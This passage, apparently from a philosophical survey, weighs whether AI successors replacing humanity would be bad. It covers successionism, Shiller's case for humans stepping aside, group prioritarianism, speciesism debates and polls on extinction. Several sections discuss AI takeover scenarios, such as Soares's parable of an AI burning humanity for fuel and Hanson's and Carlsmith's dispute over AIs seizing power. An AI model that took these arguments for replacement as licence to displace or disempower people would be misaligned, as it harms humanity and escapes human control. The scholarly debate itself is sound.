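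The critic who works on alignment offered a simple model of why anyone should expect to do better under human control. In the model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. A human future gives each of the thousand equal weight, so yours gets one part in a thousand. If AIs draw their values at random from the whole million, yours gets one part in a million on average. The model exaggerates the gap, because AIs trained on human writing would not draw their values at random. But its conclusion holds as long as human values are closer to yours than AI values are, which seems likely unless alignment goes well.

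Barnett objects that the same reasoning should make us fear our own descendants. Everyone now alive will die and leave the world to people with different values. Utilitarianism, for example, hardly existed five hundred years ago. The critics reply that upbringing, culture and shared biology keep each human generation fairly close to the last. That seems right about our grandchildren but much less obvious about people living a million years from now.

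Other critics go further and argue that human values are our only guide to what is good. They say we cannot write down everything we care about, so we ourselves are the best guide to it, and AIs will not share that guide. Barnett asks whose values count as "ours" and suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument then sounds. The critics are right that people can only judge the future by values they actually hold, but those values need not be *about* humans, just as a love of music need not be about the person who has it. If humans matter because they carry information about what is good, a successor that carried the same information would do as well.

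There is also a case for waiting. If AIs turn out to be worthy successors, humanity can hand over to them later, but if humans go extinct, they cannot take the world back. Barnett replies that keeping this option open has value only if humans are likely to use it well, and that people die in the meantime. Both points are fair, but neither justifies an irreversible step before we know whether the AIs are conscious. The argument supports keeping humans in charge only for now. It would weaken as we learned more, and could eventually favour handing over.

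### Yudkowsky and Soares on other minds

Barnett's diagnosis does not fit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares well, though they are among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence soon. They write on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they value the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and want nothing that we want. They think humanity should build superintelligence one day, and they would consider a future locked into today's human values dystopian.

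They oppose building it now because they expect the result to be bad for almost every kind of mind. A superintelligence might not be sentient, and even a sentient one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns humanity for fuel, kills the young alien civilisations within its reach, and fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are complex, and the puppets rarely repeat themselves, but nobody is watching because the AI never had feelings and long ago dismantled itself to make more shows.

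The parable illustrates how a future can be busy and intricate yet worthless. It gives no evidence that AIs would create such a future, and Barnett, who expects them to learn human concepts from human data, would call the picture a stereotype. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the claim that an AI civilisation would be about as good as ours, so their case for delay does not depend on human species preservationism. They also call wiping out humanity a tragedy in its own right, but an equivalence theorist could agree because of the killing. They could hold their position without regretting a peaceful, childless end to humanity among flourishing AIs, although they hope that humans or their descendants will live alongside such civilisations.

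In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander would accept AIs as heirs if they were conscious, were distinct individuals, and cared about things like art and philosophy. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, squabble about politics, make art we could not follow and remember us fondly. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips.

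Alexander admits to some remaining resistance even if AIs met every condition, and examines it by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are, yet almost everyone would want to fight them off. Alexander thinks the rights to life, liberty and property explain this better than loyalty to a species does, and would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not take over by force. People would also defend themselves against other humans, so a willingness to defend humanity against attack does not show that someone values its survival for its own sake.

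### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* assumes that all of these worries have good answers. In Shiller's scenario, we can build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish. They can fall in love, write novels and appreciate mathematics, and we can leave out cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing could satisfy. Shiller argues that once such beings could live significantly better lives than humans on fewer resources, we should arrange for our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

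Under Shiller's proposal, humanity would disappear as people had fewer children, or none, without anybody being killed or coerced. Anyone who wanted children might still have a right to them. Shiller deliberately leaves open whether stepping aside would be a duty or only "the good and decent thing".

The main moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make future generations much better off if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. In support, Shiller notes that most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate, even if the people who suffered would never have been born otherwise. Since those people could not have had better lives, the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If we should avoid choosing the worse future, Shiller sees no good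 reason why we should not also choose the better one.

It is less clear that ending humanity would come at a "comparatively low cost". Scheffler predicted that people would lose heart if they knew nobody would come after them, and Shiller replies that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. This may be enough for a cancer researcher or a novelist who needs successors of some kind. But for people who love humanity, the loss is the end of humanity itself, and the company of AIs would not make up for it.

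Shiller replies to three objections. If some hardship makes life meaningful, we could give AIs the right amount, which is unlikely to be the amount that humans happen to have. If medicine could perfect humans instead, it would probably still be harder than building new minds from scratch, and humans would still need farmland. If humans add to the world's diversity, well-designed AIs could be far more varied than we are. Shiller suggests that if diversity still required humans, a token number in small communities would be enough.

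The token population would satisfy the survival preference, taken literally, because humanity would continue. Anyone who finds the offer insulting wants more than survival, perhaps for humans to flourish as a civilisation or to have a say in what happens to the world. Frick, who wants humanity to flourish and not merely survive, could also reject the offer.

Shiller accepts that sceptics may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds, deny that we owe much to future generations, or insist that humans have an irreplaceable value. Shiller can think of only one irreplaceable feature, our being a product of undirected nature, and considers it ad hoc to care so much about that. But Shiller is looking only for valuable features that AIs would lack. Cohen's point was that we can care about a particular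 valuable thing even when another has all the same features.

### Hong's group prioritarianism

Frank Hong tries to argue against replacing humanity without giving it any value beyond the well-being of its members. Hong's "supers" are artificial beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than we do. Suppose the resources needed for one happy human could support ten supers, each with a hundred times as much well-being. According to the principle Hong calls Beneficent Replacement, swapping the human for the ten supers makes the world better. If that is true of every swap, we can start with a hundred humans, make a hundred swaps, and reach the best world of all, which has no humans.

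Most theories that care only about well-being imply the principle. Give the human one unit of well-being:

- On the total view, the swap replaces 1 unit with 10 × 100 = 1,000.
- On the average view, the swap is an improvement because the newcomers are far better off than the human they replace, and so raise the average.
- Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for the worse off, for instance by taking the square root of each person's well-being before adding up. The human then counts for √1 = 1 and the supers for 10 × √100 = 100, so the advantage shrinks from a thousandfold to a hundredfold but does not disappear.

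Even if well-being above the best human level added no value, ten lives at that level would still be better than one. Some theories avoid this conclusion because they imply that a world can be better only if it is better for somebody. But these theories must also treat worlds with different people as incomparable, so they cannot imply that replacing humanity would be worse.

Hong's solution is to apply the prioritarian discount to groups. Suppose we can build either a reserve that gives 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each, or a shopping mall that gives 1,000 people 1 unit each but wipes out the bears. The mall produces twice as much well-being, yet many people would choose the reserve. Hong explains this as fairness to a worse-off group. Under "group prioritarianism", we add up the well-being within each group, apply a function that gives less weight to each further unit, and then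 add the results.

To see what this means for humans, let *x* be the percentage of resources that goes to humans and *y* the percentage that goes to supers, so that *x* + *y* = 100. Each percentage point produces 1 unit of well-being for humans or 1,000 for supers. If the function is a square root, we need to maximise

√(1000*y*) + √*x*.

At the best split, moving a little from one group to the other gains nothing, so the last bit of resources must do equal good in both places:

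√1000 / (2√*y*) = 1 / (2√*x*), which gives *y* = 1000*x*.

Humans therefore get about 0.1% of all resources, and supers get 99.9%. If the function is a logarithm instead, we maximise ln(1000*y*) + ln *x*, which equals ln 1000 + ln *y* + ln *x*. The supers' efficiency only adds the constant ln 1000, which doesn't affect the best split, so each group gets half. A cube root would give humans about 3%.

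The square root protects humans only weakly. The best split scores about 316.4, and giving everything to the supers scores 316.2, so losing humanity would make the world only about 0.05% worse. Taken literally, the logarithm makes it infinitely bad for a group's well-being to fall to zero. We cannot choose between these functions on fairness alone, and the choice determines whether human extinction counts as a negligible loss or the worst possible outcome.

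The choice of groups matters just as much. The theory reduces to ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and to something like the total view if humans and supers form one group. Hong suggests that a division into groups matters when it helps explain large differences in well-being, and that we should check any proposed division against our judgments about who ought to get what. But one of those judgments is whether humans should keep a share, so the theory cannot give much independent support to the view that they should. Hong openly wants to recruit believers in well-being to "Team Humanity".

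Group prioritarianism values only well-being for its own sake, so it does not make humanity's survival a final value. Humans keep a share because that is fair to a group that would otherwise get nothing, and polar bears would have the same kind of claim. Human well-being has no full substitute, since extra well-being for AIs counts for less and less as they gain more. But if humans and AIs gradually merged until group membership made little difference, the reason for preserving humans as a separate group would disappear.

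### The forest and the superforest

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to take our place. A parable from one of its critics suggests why arguments for replacement can feel wrong even to people who cannot refute them. You are walking in a forest when a "forest successionist" offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones. You say you prefer real plants. When asked why, you mention that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The successionist promises plastic plants with more of all those properties, and accuses you of depriving future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

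The critic argues that nobody can list everything they value about a forest, let alone about love or human life, so a replacement built from such a list may lack something they value. This is a good reason to be cautious and to doubt that a copy is complete, but it does not show that the original would still matter if the copy left nothing out.

One reader objected that the parable is unfair because it makes the replacement plastic. The forests of the eastern United States are hardly untouched, since less than 1% of the original forest remains and the American chestnut has all but vanished. The reader imagines a living superforest instead, with trees as tall as redwoods, natural handholds for climbing, walkways between the branches, peaches, fireflies, and bears that never attack anyone. Many people would be delighted with such a forest. The reader would happily give up many poorer forests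 for it, but not every forest on Earth, because variety is valuable.

Someone might agree that the superforest is better in every way and still not want to lose the wood where they played as a child. Their attachment doesn't depend on a mistake about the superforest, and improving the superforest further wouldn't address it. Someone who accepted every assumption in Shiller's argument and still preferred humanity would have a similar kind of attachment.

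Not everyone has such a preference, at least for the distant future. Another reader felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and did not think of either as "us". Someone asked whether the reader would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot. The reader answered that they were not planning to have children, and that today's robots were not generally better than babies.

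## Is favouring one's own species a prejudice or a loyalty?

Anyone who would choose a human future over one of equally happy and accomplished AIs is favouring their own species. Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*, argues that favouring humans merely because they are human is a prejudice like racism. Others compare it to loyalty to a family or a people, which most of us accept and often admire.

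### Singer's comparison with racism

Singer (1974), in *All Animals Are Equal*, starts from the campaigns for black and women's liberation and argues that the principle behind them also covers other species. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Racism and sexism are wrong because they give some people's interests less weight than the same interests of others.
2. They would be wrong even if the groups differed in intelligence or strength, so equality does not depend on ability.
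3. To have interests, a being needs only the capacity to suffer or to enjoy things.
4. Many animals have that capacity.
5. In itself, a being's species has no more bearing than its race on how much its interests matter.
6. So giving an animal's interests less weight because it is not human is a prejudice of the same kind.

*Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* quotes Singer's reason for the second step, that equality is "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact". If equality rested on facts about intelligence, racists could try to defend discrimination with test scores. But once we agree that ability makes no difference to how much a human's pain matters, we cannot discount an animal's pain because the animal is less clever. Singer's critics mostly attack the fifth step.

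Singer holds that equal pains count equally, but that killing is more serious when the victim is a person, meaning a being aware of itself as existing over time. If an AI could suffer and was self-aware in this way, its pain would count as much as equal human pain, and it would be a person in Singer's sense. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett argues that anyone who wants to treat such AIs as property needs a reason other than that the AIs aren't human.

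Preferring that humanity survive need not conflict with any of this. If the human and AI futures contain equal welfare, a person could give every interest the same weight and let a fondness for humans break the tie. The conflict arises in cases like Shiller's, where the AIs would live much better lives than ours and the fondness would have to outweigh that difference in welfare.

### Williams on the human point of view

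Bernard Williams, whose idea of kinship with our own kind Finneron-Burns borrowed, wrote the best-known reply to Singer. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams (2006) argues that people can favour humans without thinking that humans matter more to the universe. He holds that there is no cosmic point of view from which anything matters more or less. People who feel insignificant because the universe is so large think that humanity has failed a test of cosmic importance, but no such test exists. Humans are more important *to us*, which is unsurprising, since we are human.

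Critics may say that "because they're human" is still no reason for special treatment. Williams replies that it works as a reason all the time. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking about their abilities. Racists, when pressed, usually had to add something to "because he's black", such as a false claim about intelligence, but we add nothing to "because she's human".

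Williams admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, whose criticisms Grau (2016) sets out and answers in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, points out that racists could also treat race as a reason that needs no support. That seems right, and being open about it would not make them any less prejudiced.

Williams also asks Singer why self-awareness and rationality should matter when being human does not. If they matter because we value them, then humanity matters too, because we also value it. If they matter because the universe is simply better for containing them, the argument relies on the cosmic point of view again. But *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a critical outline of the essay, observes that Singer's side doesn't need the cosmic point of view either, because a human being can judge from a human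 point of view that species makes no difference. Williams has shown that loyalty to humanity need not rest on a mistake about the universe, but a loyalty can be bad without that mistake, such as the loyalty some white people might feel to white people.

Williams has another reason for rejecting the comparison with racism. A white man who thinks that the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. Other animals cannot argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. This argument applies to cows but would not apply to AIs that could argue back, and Williams says the same about intelligent aliens.

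Singer's published reply concerns another part of the essay. Utilitarians sometimes imagine an ideal observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally, and Williams claims that anyone who did so would want to destroy the planet. Singer answers, in a passage Grau quotes, that the observer would take on everyone's pleasures as well, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect the total to favour destruction. Grau responds that no sane person could bear so much suffering, however much pleasure came with it. Singer's position seems stronger, because we can count everyone's interests equally without feeling all their suffering and pleasure.

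### The benevolent aliens

Williams ends with a thought experiment in which aliens arrive who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity", much as Basque separatists defend a Basque identity.

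The aliens might go further and conclude that we are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams thinks that collaborators who rely only on principles they share with the aliens might have to agree. For all they could tell, any reluctance they felt might be one more selfish prejudice. Williams says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

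But we have impartial reasons to resist being killed, as Scott Alexander's case of the invading alien fleet showed. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. For the alien case to test only loyalty, the aliens would have to ask us to die out peacefully, as in Shiller's proposal.

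Many people would still side with humanity. But governments also ask "which side are you on?" in wartime to silence doubts about whether their side is right. Someone who answers "humanity's" has stated their loyalty but hasn't shown that it is a good one. Williams accepts that people can argue about the merits of group loyalties, and that such loyalties often come with lies and violence.

Williams also remarks that critically minded people tend to distrust group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans dominate every other animal but would be weaker than a superintelligence. This may be why loyalty to our own species can look ugly when it is used to justify slaughtering animals, but honourable when it motivates people to resist a superintelligence.

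### Do people favour humans or persons?

According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Shelly Kagan asks what argument Singer has for saying that "pain is pain" whoever feels it. Singer dismisses the intuition that human pain matters more, but Kagan thinks we could offer little except intuition to justify a moral line between beings that feel and beings that do not. Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* that Kagan has misconstrued the argument.

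Kagan suggests that people who seem to favour humans really favour persons and beings that could be persons. This would cover human infants, whom Singer does not count as persons. The philosopher David DeGrazia doubts that merely being able to become a person should give a being extra weight. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* agrees with Kagan that people can be speciesists without being prejudiced, but argues for this differently because many philosophers found Kagan's argument deeply unsatisfactory.

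Kagan's view might justify putting people before hens, but it gives no reason to prefer humans to AIs that are also persons. It is easy to confuse a preference for persons with a preference for humans. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* argues that we may put humans first just because they are human, and need no other justification. But it also says that humans are worth caring about for certain "people-y qualities", which some animals have to a degree, and that its author would be glad to meet peaceful, artistic aliens. An AI could have these qualities too, although the author doubts that an art generator does.

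Savulescu tries to show that species does not matter to us by imagining that half the people around us turn out to have bodies based on silicon instead of carbon. We would probably not be very bothered. Grau replies that this shows only that the biological concept of species does not matter to us. Our everyday idea of humanity is much older than genetics and would include our silicon neighbours. This is a good defence of loyalty to humanity, but it makes the boundary of humanity less clear. If people made of silicon can be "one of us", perhaps AIs that had lived among us for long enough could be too.

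Ignoring species altogether also raises a problem, because it might require us to put insects before humans. Suppose moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an average insect has one millionth of a human's capacity. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2026) puts the number of insects at about 10<sup>19</sup>, so together they would count for as much as 10<sup>13</sup> humans, over a thousand times the present population. Some readers will take this as a reason to let species matter after all, while others will suspect that their reluctance to put insects first is the bias Singer describes.

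### Would you replace your family?

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) prefers "my own kind" to AIs without claiming that humans are better, and agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. We would not sterilise or kill our relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and Panickssery sees no more reason to welcome the replacement of humanity.

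Sterilising or killing *anyone's* relatives would be wrong, so the example needs changing to show partiality. Suppose a hospital offered to swap your newborn for a healthier, sweeter-tempered baby, and you knew that each child's life would be equally good either way. Most parents would refuse, and few people would call them prejudiced.

Panickssery also says the preference is hardwired, but that would not justify it. One commenter reports an equally hardwired wish to hurt opponents, and works hard to suppress it.

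A species is like a family in some ways, but most of its members are strangers to each other. Parents who keep their baby are protecting a particular child, while someone who wants humanity to last another million years is mostly thinking of people who don't exist yet. That wish is closer to wanting a family line to continue. Many people want this for their own family, but they rarely think it a great wrong when a line dies out because its last members chose not to have children.

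Families also take in new members. One commenter asked whether Panickssery would mind if her grandchildren adopted a genetically distant human, or a clever and sociable alien. Another thought we might one day create beings we loved the way we love grandchildren. Panickssery accepts gradual change, such as apes evolving into humans, provided that each generation descends from the one before and people endorse the change. But for her, a successor's good character is not enough, and it matters how the successor replaces us. She distinguishes the evolution of apes into humans from a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

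### Is a species more like a nation?

In the discussion under *The standard case for delaying AI* (2025), Barnett compares people who care about the human species beyond its members to a nationalist who puts the nation's survival above the welfare of everyone living in it. Barnett admits to being partial to family, friends and many other people now alive, but not to the species.

A nation does seem the closer match. Nations, like species, consist mostly of strangers and outlive their members, and people usually belong to them by birth. But nationalism also has milder forms. A Welsh patriot can want Wales to last without believing that the Welsh are superior, or that any number of them should suffer so that it does.

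Barnett offers a choice to show how little most people care about the species:

- **Scenario A:** Everyone gets a hundred years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens colonise the world.
- **Scenario B:** Everyone gets two hellish years and then dies in pain, and a completely different set of biological humans takes over.

Barnett suspects that most people would choose A, even though humanity goes extinct in it. That is probably true, but it shows only that they would not sacrifice so much for the species to survive. Most patriots would not let all their compatriots die in agony to save the nation either, yet they may still love it for its own sake.

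If loyalty to a group depends on real ties between its members, we also need to know what ties us to future humans. One of Barnett's critics suggests that each generation inherits obligations from the past and owes something to the next, so we have no right to trade away our successors' influence to AIs. The same critic thinks we have far fewer obligations to people in the distant future, so this kind of loyalty, like the projects Handfield describes, would give us little reason to care about the next million years.

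### Hanson's charge of "othering"

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who fear AI are treating it much as people have often treated foreigners. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans, because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder everyone, seize power or steal, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
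2. Neither expectation is true.
3. So their greater fear of AIs is best explained as arbitrary partiality towards their own group.

Carlsmith answers that many of the people most worried about AI, such as Yudkowsky, do care about conscious machines. Some differences also justify fear. If Bob likes murdering people and you do not, it is not bigotry to worry when Bob gains power. Ethics also has to draw lines. We think it is fine to own a laptop but not a slave, and we need to be able to explain the difference.

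The argument therefore depends on the second step. Hanson expects AIs to resemble us because developers will design them for human jobs, and because laws and incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from an AI that fits into the economy to one that shares our values, and assumes too readily that laws protecting humans would still work if AIs held most of the power. Like Barnett, Hanson argues that future humans will differ from us more than we expect. Carlsmith replies that if their values would horrify us even on reflection, we have reason to worry about future humans as well as AIs. But Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort with trying to control what later generations value.

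In a comment, Barnett adds that Hanson also objects to the assumption that AIs would act as one bloc. Clever people could perhaps overpower everyone else if they joined forces, but they do not think of themselves as a side, and AIs might not either. Another commenter doubts that this would matter much to us unless many of the AIs were reliably on our side.

Carlsmith's answer defends people who fear what AIs might do, but not those who would still prefer humans to harmless, conscious AIs with good values. Those people have to admit that they favour humans and deny that this is arbitrary.

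### Whom does the loyalty bind?

*Alignment and succession* argues that people may have goals "just because you have them", without proving that anything else would be worse. If that is right, people may want humanity to continue for its own sake, much as parents may favour their own children. But parents cannot expect their neighbours to favour those children too. Panickssery agrees that it would be weird to tell other people to prefer her family to their own, though she expects most humans to share the wish for the species to survive. Conscious AIs might not share it. They could have the same permission to favour their own kind, and would not be mistaken to hope for a future full of AIs.

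Williams's theory of reasons has a similar result. As Grau explains it, people have a reason to do something only if they could arrive at it by sound deliberation from what already motivates them, including their loyalties and emotional habits. Savulescu objects that parents who did not care about their children would then have no reason to start. Grau replies that deliberation and imagination could still lead such parents to care. But a conscious AI, or a human who felt no attachment to the species, might have no motive to start from. On Williams's view, our love of humanity would not give either of them a reason to preserve the species.

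Permission to favour one's own also has limits. Parents may spend their savings on their own children but may not steal from anyone else's, and humans who prefer their own species may not torment AIs that can suffer. Declining to create AIs is easier to defend. A commenter on Panickssery's post argued that AIs who never exist have no preferences that we could frustrate. Another objected that such AIs would have been glad to exist, and that we have the same responsibility to possible beings as to actual ones. People who feel that adding happy lives is neutral will side with the first commenter, but they must then accept that future humans have no claim to be created either.

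The role someone is acting in can also matter. A mother may favour her son at home but not as the judge at his trial. In *Longtermist EA’s Hidden Human Bias*, JKM (2026) accuses effective altruists who focus on the long-term future of promising impartiality while assuming a special status for humans. One commenter replied that the bias was neither hidden nor unwelcome, and suggested one school of thought that openly serves human interests and another that tries to be completely impartial. JKM was disappointed, and asked who could be impartial if effective altruists could not. The commenter's proposal would at least let donors know which kind of advice they were getting.

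## How do people in fact hold the preference?

Surveys could help show whether people value humanity's survival for its own sake, but asking whether extinction would be bad is not enough. Someone who says yes might be thinking of their own death, their grandchildren, or the end of science. To find out whether people value survival apart from such concerns, researchers would have to run the removal test on a large sample, asking respondents to choose between equally good human and AI futures and explain their choice. The main studies of attitudes to extinction have asked simpler questions, so they give only indirect evidence.

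### Is the end of humanity worse than the deaths?

Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was greater because only the last destroys the whole future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction about most people by comparing no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80% rather than 99% to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

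Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The researchers put the question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, and gave some of them one of four altered versions. In the first, the catastrophe killed zebras. In the second, it made people sterile instead of killing them. The third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct, and the fourth described that future as long and better than today in every way. The researchers also asked 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share of those with the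 expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

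The low figures in the first row do not show that people are indifferent to the end of humanity. Suppose there are 8 billion people, each death counts as one unit of badness, and the end of humanity adds *S* units on top of the deaths. The first difference is then 6.4 billion units and the second is 1.6 billion + *S*, so the second is greater only if *S* is more than 4.8 billion. A person could think the end of humanity added as much badness as four billion deaths and still say the first difference was greater. The question also leaves open what *S* consists of, which might be future happiness, lost knowledge or humanity itself.

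Nobody dies in the sterility version, so *S* does not have to outweigh billions of deaths. Yet most people in both countries found the first difference greater, and the American figure was not significantly higher than for the basic question. This could mean that many people care little about the species as such. But participants were not told that universal sterility would end humanity, and some may not have thought that far ahead.

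Schubert and colleagues chose zebras because their extinction would probably have little effect on humans. The participants who judged losing the last fifth of zebras to be worse than losing the first four-fifths were therefore probably not thinking of anything zebras do for us. That suggests many people can care about a species as well as its individual members. The researchers think fewer people answered this way about humans because they felt so strongly for the human victims.

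Describing a very good future produced the largest increase in the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. We would expect this if people wanted humanity to continue only for the sake of happy lives, but also if they valued humanity for its own sake on condition that life was good, or if they valued both humanity and happiness. Unlike the long-term reminder, the description also included the loss of all human knowledge and culture, which may explain some of the increase. Testing a version in which future lives were only just worth living would help distinguish between these explanations. If many people still found extinction uniquely bad, future happiness could hardly be their main reason.

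### Would a painless extinction be bad?

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two samples of Americans (185 and 251 people) and one sample in China (143 people). In each sample, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next hundred years. Fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The similar answers in two such different countries suggest that the judgment is not specific to one culture, though the samples were small.

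American participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad. So most of them probably object to more than the suffering. But a painless extinction within a century could still cut short the lives of people now alive, and participants may have objected to that.

Coleman and colleagues also asked participants to rate a list of reasons why extinction would be bad. Participants most strongly endorsed the reasons that it would destroy all human progress, that we have a duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would be in pain. AIs that continued our science and art could preserve much of the progress, and the pain doesn't depend on who lives afterwards. The duty to future generations is harder to interpret, since people may think we owe it to future individuals or to humanity as a whole. None of the three is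 clearly a wish for humans to exist for their own sake. But people who value something for its own sake often struggle to say why, so they may choose a more respectable-sounding reason from a list.

### What have polls asked about AI?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, summarized an American poll in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The summary lists "replacement" and "extinction" among people's top reasons for not developing such AI. In the full results, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the replacement item is about AI replacing human decision-making, not the human species. Of the 2,000 adults polled, 65% called this a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

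Slightly more, 66%, said the same about the potential extinction of humanity. But the figure was also 66% for AI becoming impossible to control, and 65% for the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology. Extinction might have stood out if respondents had weighed each danger separately, so many were probably expressing a general unease about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, but they may mostly have been worried about being killed themselves.

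In another poll, reported in Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026), Blue Rose Research asked roughly 2,000 Americans about the kinds of future that AI companies present as success. 67% had a negative view of a future run by AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. Humans are still alive in these futures, so people were objecting to something other than extinction. Many of them would presumably also reject Shiller's offer to keep a token number of humans in small communities.

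We can't tell from any of these results whether people would mind if humanity died out peacefully and conscious AIs lived equally good lives in its place. Researchers who asked people this directly would also have to distinguish a wish for humans to exist from a wish for humans to be in charge.

### Barnett's two scenarios

Barnett accepts that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond their fear of death, but thinks this wish is usually not much stronger than their desire to stay alive themselves. One of Barnett's arguments is that most people would probably choose the century of utopia followed by extinction over the two hellish years followed by new humans.

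These scenarios differ both in whether humanity survives and in how well everyone now alive fares. A cleaner comparison would give everyone now alive the same century of utopia and the same painless death, and change only who comes next:

- **Aliens:** Conscious aliens settle the Earth and live good lives.
- **New humans:** Biological humans who are unrelated to us, and know nothing of our culture, settle the Earth and live equally good lives.
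- **Descendants:** Our own descendants inherit our culture and live equally good lives.

People who preferred the new humans to the aliens would be favouring their own species, regardless of family or cultural ties. People who were indifferent between those two but preferred the descendants would care about ancestry or culture instead. The third future is harder to match with the others because many people's idea of utopia includes raising children, so the survey would have to say that people raised children in all three.

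Researchers could use the same futures to measure how strong the preference is, by shortening the utopia that comes before the new humans until people no longer prefer that future. Someone who would give up one year of utopia but not ten has a real but modest preference for humans. Researchers could then replace the aliens with AIs to see whether people feel differently about successors we made.

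### What do people's spending and priorities show?

Barnett also argues from how people spend their time and money. If people cared about humanity far more than about their own well-being, Barnett says, parents would save most of their income for their descendants or for humanity. Instead, most people spend it on themselves and their children, and give relatively little to charity or later generations.

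One critic replied that people reasonably expect to have almost no influence on whether humanity survives. Suppose that giving away half your income would make extinction less likely by one in a hundred billion. Even if humanity's survival mattered a million times as much to you as your own life, that reduction in risk would be worth only a hundred-thousandth of your life to you, so you might sensibly keep the money. Saving is also a poor measure of how much people care about humanity's survival, because it mostly makes future people richer, not more likely to exist. The critic suggested imagining a vote on whether to accept a much higher risk of extinction in exchange for a few extra years of life, and thought people would clearly vote against it.

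Lack of influence is a weaker excuse in a poll, however, because naming a priority takes little effort. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% of all the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The "don't care" in the title goes too far, because a voter could care a lot about AI and still care more about two other things. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that survival matters more to most people than anything else.

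The American participants in the study by Coleman and colleagues likewise ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But they thought governments could reduce the risk, rating their ability to do so at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 for typical citizens. In another of the surveys, the median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk, up from the 2% they thought it was already spending. People therefore seem to want governments to do much more to prevent extinction, but not at the expense of healthcare and education.

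### Weak preferences and derivative preferences

Barnett's arguments are about how strong the preference is, which is separate from whether it is final. A preference is weak if other considerations easily outweigh it, and derivative if it is not final. Someone may enjoy a tune for its own sake but not bother to cross the road to hear it, so their preference for hearing it is weak but not derivative. A diabetic's wish for insulin is derivative but extremely strong.

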